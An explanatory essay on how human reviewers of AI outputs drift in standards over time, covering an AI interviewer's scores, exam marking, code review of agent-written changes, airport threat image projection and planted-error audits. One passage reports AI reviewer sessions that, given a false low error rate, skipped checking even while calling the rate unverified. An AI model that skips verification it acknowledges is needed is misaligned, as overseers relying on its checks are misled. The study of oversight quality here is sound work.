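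This suggests that one severity figure per reviewer is not enough. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed about whether the video froze. They differed most on checklist items that required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. With B scoring 43% of a batch, the average latency score drops by about 0.6 standard deviations, so engineers who trusted the raw averages might have looked for a delay that didn't exist.

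### Checking the scores against complaints

Applicants can complain by filing a support ticket, and the company has daily counts from 5 May. Zhang and Esposito compared tickets about interviews with tickets about other technical issues, which the same people file through the same system. The ratio of interview tickets to other technical tickets fell by about 10% a month up to 17 September, and the ratio of interview tickets to estimated interviews fell by 7% a month. The number of interview tickets grew, but more slowly than the number of interviews.

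The tickets are useful evidence that Zara really improved, because the reviewers had no influence on them. But the headline figures make this evidence look stronger than it is, because they include September, which came after the last reviewed batch. Up to the end of August, the falls were 8% and 4% a month, and neither was statistically significant. Starting in June instead of May makes them 18% and 14%. The tickets also can't be used to check the first six weeks of scores, when the critical-failure rate was rising from about 3% towards its peak of 6%.

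The mix of applicants also changed over the summer. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito suggest that people without a contact at the company may complain more readily, in which case the real improvement was larger than measured. That is a guess, and applicants' standards for complaining can drift too. They may equally have become used to AI interviewers and now put up with more.

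At best, the fall in interview tickets confirms that Zara improved, but it is little help in estimating by how much. Tickets would probably still have fallen if Zara had improved only half as much as the scores suggest and the reviewers' growing leniency had accounted for the rest of the increase.

### When all the reviewers drift together

The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity is constant. Zhang and Esposito partly tested this by measuring the gap between A and B in each of the nine batches that both reviewers scored. B was always stricter, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, with both extremes in June, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that it was constant. The gap showed no lasting trend, but at least one reviewer's severity probably changed by nearly as much as Zara's total improvement since May.

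A steady gap would have been less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that, on top of their individual differences, all the reviewers have become more lenient by the same amount $\delta_t$ by the time of batch $t$. The model is then

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \delta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}.$$

Subtracting B's average from A's in the same batch removes both $\theta_t$ and $\delta_t$ and leaves $\gamma_A - \gamma_B$. The gap is the same whether the shared drift is zero or enormous. Following A alone doesn't help either, because A's average changes by

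$$\Delta\theta + \Delta\delta.$$

The scores determine only the sum $\theta_t + \delta_t$. Adding five points to $\delta_t$ and subtracting five from $\theta_t$ produces exactly the same scores, so no amount of extra data of the same kind can show which values are right, even if it comes from a third reviewer who drifts with the others.

In the table, two reviewers score an AI system out of 100 in March and again in August. In one August scenario, the system has improved and the reviewers haven't changed. In the other, the system has got worse and both reviewers have become eight points more lenient.

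| | March | August: better system, same standards | August: worse system, looser standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's quality by the March standard | 70 | 73 | 65 |
| Shared leniency | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| A's average for new recordings | 70 | 73 | 73 |
| B's average for new recordings | 60 | 63 | 63 |
| Gap between A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A's average for the March recordings | 70 | 70 | 78 |

Everything the reviewers produce in their normal work is identical in the two versions of August. Only rescoring the March recordings separates them. The system's behaviour in an old recording cannot change, so if A's average for those recordings rises from 70 to 78, A has become more lenient by eight points. Subtracting this from the apparent improvement of three leaves a decline of five. (Rescoring would also catch a change in A's severity that B did not share.)

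Agreement between reviewers can rise as they become more lenient. Meadows and Billington, in a 2005 review of research on exam marking, note that percentage agreement is inflated when most verdicts fall into one category. If two reviewers each flag 10% of outputs at random, they agree on 82% of outputs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If both drift to flagging 2%, they agree on 96%, although they are still flagging at random.

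Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't distinguish shared drift from a change in Zara. They assume there was no shared drift, which they find plausible because the checklist and the team stayed much the same. For leniency to explain the whole adjusted rise, A would have had to become about half a standard deviation more lenient in under five months, with B becoming more lenient at the same rate from late May. This is conceivable, since the shift would be smaller than the difference between A and B.

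The scores for separate areas make a general rise in leniency unlikely, though. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, and the share with sound and picture out of step fell from 16% to almost zero. Engineers had worked on both problems. They had not worked on handling interruptions, and those scores stayed flat, although a general rise in leniency should have raised them too. Greater leniency about conversation structure in particular could still account for part of the improvement.

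The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, and no recorded update explains it. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of an April update, an unrecorded change to Zara, or a different mix of applicants. But reviewer B had joined on 21 May, and two reviewers who start comparing notes might well adjust their standards. Nothing in the study indicates that they did. Rescoring a few April recordings in June could have ruled out a change in their standards.

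### Repeated items in practice

Test organisers have used the same logic. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide school test in which the first year's papers were scored again before the two years were compared, so that a change in the markers would not be mistaken for a change in the pupils. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applies this logic to AI models that score other AI systems, and proves that a change in the system under test cannot affect scores on a fixed set of old items. When Li replaced the AI judge with a newer version, the method detected the change in all 60 trial runs.

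People are harder to test this way because they may remember an item and their scores vary a good deal anyway. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas out of 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, participants rated six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. Between rounds, the team tuned the system to the first set of ratings. The AI's ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated human idea scored 0.44 points higher, so the AI's apparent improvement disappeared once the team subtracted the change in the reviewers' scoring.

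The study illustrates the correction well but is weak evidence of drift. The rise of 0.44 could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the team's own figures give another reason to doubt it. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. The AI ideas that did not repeat scored 0.57 points higher in the second round, but AI ideas overall rose by only 0.29, so the repeated ones must have stayed roughly level. If the researchers had become more lenient, their ratings of those ideas should have risen too.

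### Drift among people who mark exams

Exam boards have worried about severity for much longer than AI companies have, and the evidence on whether an examiner's severity changes over time is mixed. Meadows and Billington describe a study by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 examiners marked writing for seven days and then marked the first day's scripts again. Ten of them were significantly more lenient or more severe on the last day than on the first. But Lunz and O'Neil found that most judges kept their own level of leniency over ten years, even though they were retrained before each session. Experience may matter, since the severity of novices changed nearly four times as much as that of experts when Myford followed judges of school drama performances for a month.

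Some of what looks like drift is ordinary inconsistency. At California State University, readers unknowingly rescored two essays after a year and gave the same mark out of six only 20% of the time. That makes any one mark unreliable, but if the changes went in both directions, the readers as a group may not have become stricter or more lenient.

Over longer periods, *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) found that individual markers of a national English exam changed enough between 2002 and 2014 that a marker's severity was hard to predict from one year to the next. This may matter little for students. A study summarised in Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimated that accumulated drift changed scores by less than one point on tests with ranges of more than 400 points.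 Measurement Inc. is a testing company, so it benefits from this result, but the result is plausible because a test score combines many answers and the drifts of different markers partly cancel out.

Reviewers' individual drifts would not cancel out if everyone drifted in the same direction, and people who review an AI system have more reason to drift together than exam markers do. Exam research has found contrast effects, in which the same average essay gets a lower mark after a run of good essays than after poor ones. According to Meadows and Billington, neither warning markers about this nor giving them model essays for comparison made a difference. Contrast effects may wear off after a few essays, and they mostly affect average essays. But everyone who reviews the same AI sees its outputs improve at the same time, so a middling output could come to look worse to all of them at once.

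Monitoring can also cause drift. In one exam, some examiners who had been too lenient in earlier checks were too severe in checks late in the marking period, perhaps because they had overcorrected.

### Criteria that change during grading

The exam studies mostly assume a fixed marking scheme and test whether people apply it consistently. People who grade AI outputs often start without a settled scheme. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes nine software developers using EvalGen, a tool that turns written criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. In the standard task, an AI model had picked out the names of things such as brands from 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade its outputs, but they discovered those criteria through grading.

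Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and distinguish two kinds. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them at first rejected any output that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how the model's outputs varied, they wanted to accept an output if most of its words were proper nouns.

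One of those two also gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Judging by those grades alone, the developer's standard would have appeared steady even though it had changed.

The sessions lasted about an hour, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the developers' criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs people happened to see, and a new model would produce different outputs. Attune, the scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), builds on this finding by helping people derive their scoring rules from the outputs instead of asking for the rules in advance.

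Zara's record gives a good reason to let criteria change. The company also scored test versions of Zara before releasing them, and in June one of these got much worse. Its average impression score, which came almost entirely from one reviewer, fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the checklist index barely moved, from 0.02 to −0.11. Whatever bothered the reviewer was not on the checklist, and someone who kept to the original criteria would have reported that almost nothing was wrong.

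### When a changed standard is learning

Reviewers who add a criterion because a new kind of fault has appeared are usually learning. The developers who relaxed the rule about proper nouns are harder to judge, because their grades would look the same whatever their reason. They may have learned that an occasional common noun would do their product no harm. But they may have relaxed the rule because the model kept breaking it, in which case they let the model's performance set the standard they were measuring it by.

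Independent reference answers can settle the matter where they exist. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on an English writing test for schools in England, compared markers with "true" marks agreed by a panel of experts. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too severe and experienced markers 0.4 too severe. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark. Someone who saw only the rising marks might have suspected slipping standards, but both groups had moved closer to the experts. (They knew that the checks were taking place and that they could lose their jobs, so they may have marked less carefully the rest of the time.)

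Practice alone doesn't guarantee such an improvement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. They sometimes gave more credit for length and apparent effort than for correct facts.

There are no known correct scores for Zara's interviews, and Zhang and Esposito say they can't tell whether A or B is right. Rescoring old recordings would show how far a reviewer's standard had moved, but not whether the new standard was better. Suppose the reviewers stopped penalising two-second pauses. If applicants answer just as fully after these pauses as after shorter ones, the reviewers have probably learned that the pauses don't matter. If applicants start talking over Zara or think the call has dropped, the reviewers have just got used to the pauses.

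Reviewers' learning distorts the trend in an AI system's scores as much as drift does. The new markers in the 2009 report would have made pupils' writing appear to improve by half a mark, although the change was in the markers. But reviewers who have drifted should return to the old standard, while those who have learned something should keep the new one and apply it to the old outputs too. Several developers in the EvalGen study did this unprompted, changing grades they had already given.

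## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Software companies keep unusually good records of code review. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read line by line. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague comments, asks for corrections or approves it. Someone then merges the change into the main version of the program. If it causes trouble later, a programmer can revert it, which restores the old code. The system logs every step, so a company can count how many changes passed their tests, how many it merged and how many it later reverted.

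Counts of passed tests, merges and reversals don't measure the reviewer directly. Passing tests shows only that the code does what somebody thought to test. A merge usually reflects the reviewer's own approval, so the merge rate can rise because she has become more lenient. Reversals depend least on her judgment, because somebody has to notice a problem after she has finished her review.

### Twice as many changes at one company

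*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should merge twice as many changes within a year, with the help of AI. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

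Reviewing changed much more.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the "before" shares held in early 2025, then of every 100 changes, 11 had no human review and people commented on 39. By the end there were 310 changes for every original 100, of which 99 had no human review and people commented on 65. Unreviewed changes had therefore grown ninefold, while changes with comments had grown by about two-thirds. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median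 change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The study measured how long changes waited, but not how long anyone spent reading them. AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments and were as likely as other changes to get a human review. Reviewers therefore seem to have become less thorough with all changes, not just AI-labelled ones.

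Some of this wasn't drift, because late in the period the company decided to send changes through AI review and automatic approval. The silent approvals are harder to classify because the records don't show whether the reviewer read the code.

### What a steady reversal rate leaves open

On a favourable reading, the company's review process still worked, with tests and AI reviewers catching what people no longer looked for and people still commenting where it mattered. The researchers also checked whether programmers opened bug fixes more often in the same repository (a project's store of code) in the week or two after making an AI-labelled change. They did, but they also opened more new features, which suggests that they were simply busier. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out other harm to quality.

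The less favourable reading is that reversals miss most faults, because programmers usually repair bad code instead of undoing it. *ReDef* (2025), which studied software defect prediction, found that reversals made up only about 13% of fix-related changes across 22 projects. Suppose reviewers miss faults in 2% of changes and programmers revert 13% of those. If reviewers became careless enough to miss faults in 4% of changes, the reversal rate would rise by only 0.26 percentage points. At the company's average of about 7,000 changes a month, that is 18 more reversals, an increase that a modest fall in reversals for other reasons could hide.

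Growth also lowers the measured share of reversals, because the measure divides the reversals developers make each month by all the changes they propose that month. The company's volume grew by roughly 9% a month. If reversals typically came three months after the original change, their share would look about 22% too low, though the effect would be negligible if they came within days.

Bug fixes grew faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. More faults may have been getting through, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones. Part of the difference may also be that AI tools write clearer titles, which make fixes easier to count.

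Two studies of open-source projects show how much the choice of monitor matters. Both used AIDev, a public collection of changes that coding agents proposed, mostly in 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later changes that fixed a fault in an earlier one, and confirmed the links with human annotators and an AI judge. In the same repositories, the odds that a merged change needed such a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reversals within 90 days. The table shows the three agents with the most changes.

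| Coding agent | Reverted within 90 days | Repaired within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex ranks best on reversals, at about half the human rate of 11.5%, and worst on repairs. The studies covered somewhat different projects, and Kraishan's method could count a reversal of some other change to the same file, so the disagreement may be partly an artefact. But a manager who saw only one of these measures could misjudge Codex. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that the agent that made the original change wrote 69.6% of the repairs to agents' changes, and an agent that quickly repairs its own mistakes will have few changes reversed.

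To decide between the two readings, someone would have to know how many faults entered review as well as how many left it. Software records often preserve a change as its author first submitted it, alongside the version that the company merged. Auditors who didn't know the dates could examine both versions for a sample of changes from 2024 and 2026. Any fault that appears only in the first version was caught before the merge, and the comments would often show by whom, while any fault in both versions was missed. If the share caught had held steady, the favourable reading would be right about the process as a whole, though AI reviewers might deserve much of the credit. Records of failures in the live product, traced to the changes that caused them, would show whether the missed faults mattered. He and colleagues had neither kind of data.

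### Reviewers who approve more over time

The company's figures don't show whether individual reviewers changed their standards. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence by tracking 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in the AIDev collection. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Reviewers approved human-written changes in the same repositories less often over roughly the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient about everything.

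This is evidence of change over time, but the change may have been justified. Yu and colleagues think habituation is a more likely explanation than well-founded trust, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code could also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less, because they would find fewer faults. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved.

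Approval rates also leave out changes that nobody reviewed. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.4% of agent-written changes in popular repositories had no recorded review.

Trust in AI is unlikely to be the only reason for lighter reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes surely contained AI code that left no trace, but reviewers with too much to read may also be skimming all changes, whether or not AI wrote them.

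Developers describe becoming both less and more careful. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a survey at two points in time, one participant recalled having used the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another was spending more time checking whether code was correct and secure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers blocked a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, approving commands is not code review, and the company was promoting an automated replacement for manual approval.

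### Better checking in a second round

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at catching faults. They asked a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one visibly failed the automatic checks, and one passed them despite a hidden defect. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

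In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To catch the defect by testing, a participant had to suspect that refunds might go wrong, try a case that exposed the problem, recognise the wrong answer, and repair the code. The table shows how many attempts reached each stage.

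| Stage reached on tasks with a hidden defect | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 (91.7%) | 32 (91.4%) |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 (50.0%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 (41.7%) | 20 (57.1%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (30.6%) | 19 (54.3%) |
| Repaired it (by any route) | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

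Participants did extra checking equally often in both rounds, so an activity log would have shown no improvement. They improved most clearly at interpreting what they found. In the first round, four of the 15 who produced evidence of the defect failed to recognise it, compared with one of 20 in the second. The increase from 15 to 20 may mean that their checks were also better aimed, but it could be due to chance.

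Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three, said that failing one made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the feedback because everyone received the results. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

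The improvement is a good reason not to assume that reviewers only get worse with repetition. But it happened within one session, among people who had just learned about their mistakes and who met a hidden defect in every third task. Few reviewers at work get such prompt feedback or meet hidden defects so often. The stages also cover only defective code, so they don't show whether participants became more suspicious of correct code too.

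The extra alertness may not last long without reminders. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a single success can make a reviewer less alert.

### When checking less makes sense

Relaxing can also be the right response. Lijo's model of checking, which the first section used to explain steady escapes, shows why. A reviewer who expects a fault with probability $q$ and checks for $V$ minutes has an expected cost, in minutes, of

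$$V + q\,\bigl[(1-e^{-V/\kappa})\,R + e^{-V/\kappa}D\bigr].$$

As before, $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, $R$ the time to repair it, and $D$ the time it costs if it escapes. Differentiating shows that another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{q\,(D-R)}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa} > 1.$$

The left side is the time that the next minute of checking is expected to save. With Lijo's values ($\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$, $D = 600$) and an error rate of 10%, the first minute saves nearly 12 minutes, and checking remains worthwhile for about 12 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, the first minute saves only 1.2 minutes, and the reviewer should stop before that minute is over. She therefore spends less time looking when faults are rare, but she may still judge whatever she finds by the same standard, rather than demanding more evidence.

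Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. Each was a session of Claude Sonnet 5.5 that could check nine figures in a financial brief with a tool that counted look-ups. The instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, three in four checked nothing at 2%, about half checked everything at 5%, and all of them checked everything at 10% and above. The formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate, but nearly every reviewer checked either everything or nothing.

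In the test of over-trust, reviewers were told the error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. They missed errors because they hadn't checked for them. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help, since 26 of 40 reviewers called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

An AI's response to the costs stated in its instructions is weak evidence of how programmers behave. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also failed in other ways. In 23 of the 71 attempts, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, and more time would not necessarily have helped.

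Even in the model, reducing effort becomes hazardous when the reviewer's expectations are out of date. Suppose she has correctly learned that an agent errs in 1% of changes, so she checks each one for under a minute. An update then raises the rate to 10% without her knowing. Out of 1,000 changes, she would miss about 85 faults, compared with 8 or 9 if she had known and gone back to checking each one for 12 minutes.

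She may also check too little because other people bear the damage from errors that get through. If she counts only a tenth of that damage, so that $D$ is 60 instead of 600, she stops checking altogether at any error rate up to 10%. A company that sets a target for merged changes, as the one in He's study did, could unintentionally push reviewers in this direction.

Light checking also delays the discovery that more checking is needed. In the example with the update, the reviewer's short look catches about 15% of faults, so she would expect to find three in 200 changes after the update, whereas before it she would usually have found none. The increase might alert her, but a reviewer who had stopped checking entirely would find nothing before or after the update.

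## Measuring the reviewer as well as the output

An organisation can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by rechecking ordinary work or by giving the reviewer outputs with known faults. Rechecking takes a great deal of effort when errors are rare.

### How many known errors it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a doctor's catch rate has fallen from $p_1$ last year to $p_2$ this year. In each year, the number of known errors that she has to review is about

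$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a change that never happened to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Fall in catch rate | Known errors in each period | Ordinary outputs to recheck in each period, if 2% are wrong |
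|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 81 | about 4,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 293 | about 14,700 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | about 54,700 |

If the doctor signs 30 AI drafts a day, she takes about six months to sign 4,000, and somebody would have to check that many thoroughly for each of the two periods. Much smaller samples are close to useless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 100 outputs with two defects, where missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

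Planting 81 errors among 4,000 drafts gives the same information and adds only 2% to the doctor's reading. A hospital can also spread the errors over more people. If 20 doctors each review four or five, the hospital can detect a large fall in the department's average catch rate, but it can't tell whose rate fell.

### Threat image projection

Airports have planted known errors for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration added threat image projection to its new baggage scanners, hoping to make screeners more diligent. Many countries now require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

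The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test. If it was, she looks at the bag again without the inserted image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

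Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined how well these scores measure screeners, using about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 tests per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, but the average screener had only 345 per half-year.

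The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding one were about 1.5 times as high for a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 85%. This is useful evidence that planted errors measure real detection ability. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

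Planted threats can also reveal changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Their hit rate first dropped by 2%, then fell faster as the shift went on. Real bombs are too rare for ordinary records to show this decline.

Changes over years are harder to interpret. At the airport that Buser's team studied, the average hit rate rose past 90% over four years. The screeners may have improved, the airport may have hired better ones, or the screeners may have learned to recognise the test images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. At 345 tests per half-year, a screener would have seen an item that stayed in the library for all four years about five times.

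The screeners may also have started pressing the button more readily. The system couldn't measure false alarms because it recorded only how many other bags screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or a forgotten laptop. Where airports reward a high hit rate and don't count false alarms, one would expect screeners to start flagging more bags.

A recognisable test can also make a reviewer look better than she is. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that 24% of test images looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Their follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), measured the effect by having 83 screeners search 600 of the images. Threats that seemed to penetrate other objects were no easier to find. Screeners found threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else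 6.5 percentage points more often, but these made up only about a sixth of the images. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Easy bags distorted the results much more. Leaving out bags with little in them lowered the detection rate by about 10 points. An attacker would presumably choose a full bag, so the usual scores are too high even when every image looks real.

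Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images with harder ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because the test can no longer separate good screeners from very good ones. But this makes it harder to detect drift from the scores, since the hit rate will fall even if the screeners haven't changed. An airport that wants to do both needs to keep some of the images for comparisons over time. It might be better to make a large pool of images at once and draw a new random sample from it each year. The samples would then be about equally difficult, and nobody would see the same image twice.

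### Planting errors in AI outputs

A hospital could plant errors in AI drafts by changing a dose or deleting an allergy, much as Biro's team did in its simulation. The AI's own past mistakes would probably be the most realistic errors to plant. However, a hospital knows only about the mistakes that somebody caught, which are likely to be easier to notice than the rest. The measured catch rate would then be too high, though a fall in it would still be informative.

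Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the hospital adds errors to another 2%, the doctor sees three times as many errors as before. She will probably catch a larger share of both real and planted errors, for the same reasons as with blood cells and airport bags. Permanent planting is therefore partly a remedy, like balanced feedback, and the catch rate it measures is the one that patients get. If a hospital planted errors for only one month a year, its doctors would probably catch a larger share of errors that month than during the rest of the year.

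False alarms can be measured at the same time with fairly little work, because nobody has to recheck the thousands of drafts that the doctor passed. Someone checks only the ordinary drafts that she flagged and counts the ones that are sound. Since nearly all ordinary drafts are sound, dividing that count by the total number of ordinary drafts gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which makes it possible to estimate $d'$ and $c$.

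The strongest objection is that planted errors could reach patients in live care. An airport scanner reveals the test as soon as the screener responds, whether or not she noticed the threat. A hospital's software would likewise have to stop a planted draft when the doctor sends it. If 50 doctors each receive 81 planted errors and catch 60%, they will try to send 1,620 of them. If the software fails to stop one in 1,000, one or two false messages will reach patients because of the test. A doctor might also act on a planted error before sending the draft, for instance by phoning the patient.

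That risk seems hard to justify for drug doses when safer methods give similar information. The hospital can put the planted errors in a separate batch of old cases and ask doctors to review it as they would their usual work. Doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully, so the batch would detect a decline in their ability to spot errors but might miss a decline in how carefully they check everyday cases.

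### Rescoring an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of old outputs that reviewers score again at intervals. Unlike agreement between reviewers, it can reveal a shift that they all share.

The hospital should assemble the set before it introduces the AI, or as soon as possible afterwards, because if it started later, the baseline would be a standard that had already dropped. The set should contain sound outputs, faulty ones and many doubtful ones, because a small shift in a reviewer's standard changes her verdicts only on borderline cases. At each interval, the hospital removes the dates, mixes the old items with current ones and compares the reviewer's new verdicts on the old items with her earlier ones.

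Detecting drift can take fewer items than the table above suggests if the reviewer rescores the same ones. If 22% of the known errors go from caught to missed and only 2% go from missed to caught, about 45 errors are enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. This advantage disappears if the reviewer's verdicts vary a lot from day to day, as many exam markers' verdicts do.

Repeated scoring has a long history in exam marking, but reviewers of AI outputs have rarely used it. The obvious problem is that reviewers may remember items they have already scored. A doctor may forget a routine message within weeks but remember one about a child with ketoacidosis for years. Holding back some items until later makes it possible to check for this. If reviewers do well on the items they have seen before and badly on comparable new ones, they are remembering the answers.

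The set also goes out of date. Drafts from 2024 contain mistakes that newer models no longer make, and doctors could remain good at catching the old mistakes while missing new kinds. Replacing the whole set would break the comparison with earlier years. The usual solution in testing is to replace part of the set at a time and have reviewers score the old and new items together once, so the results can be linked.

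Reviewers may also dispute the reference answers, often with good reason. Errors in those answers need not hide drift. If a tenth of the supposedly faulty items are actually sound and the reviewer flags sound items 10% of the time, her true catch rates of 80% and 60% will appear as 73% and 55%. Both figures are too low, but the measured fall is 18 points, close to the true 20. Changing the reference answers between the two measurements would be much worse, so if experts revise an answer, the hospital should also rescore the old verdicts against it.

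### First judgments and second reviewers

The most direct way to measure how a reviewer responds to AI advice is to ask for her verdict before she sees the AI's. Where a reference answer exists, her initial verdict can also be used to measure her accuracy without the AI. These verdicts can be collected during normal work, without planting errors.

Having reviewers give their own verdict before they see the AI's answer offers little protection against wrong advice, as shown by Pesapane's radiologists and the experts who rated teaching videos. It also removes much of the time saved. A doctor who first has to write her own reply to a patient gains almost nothing from an AI draft, so for drafts the method makes sense only on a small sample. She may also rush her first verdict because she knows the AI's answer is coming, which would look like a loss of skill.

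You can estimate a reviewer's catch rate without a reference set by having a second person independently review some of the same outputs. The estimate is the share of the second reviewer's confirmed catches that the first reviewer also caught. If the second reviewer finds 50 confirmed errors and the first flagged 30 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60%.

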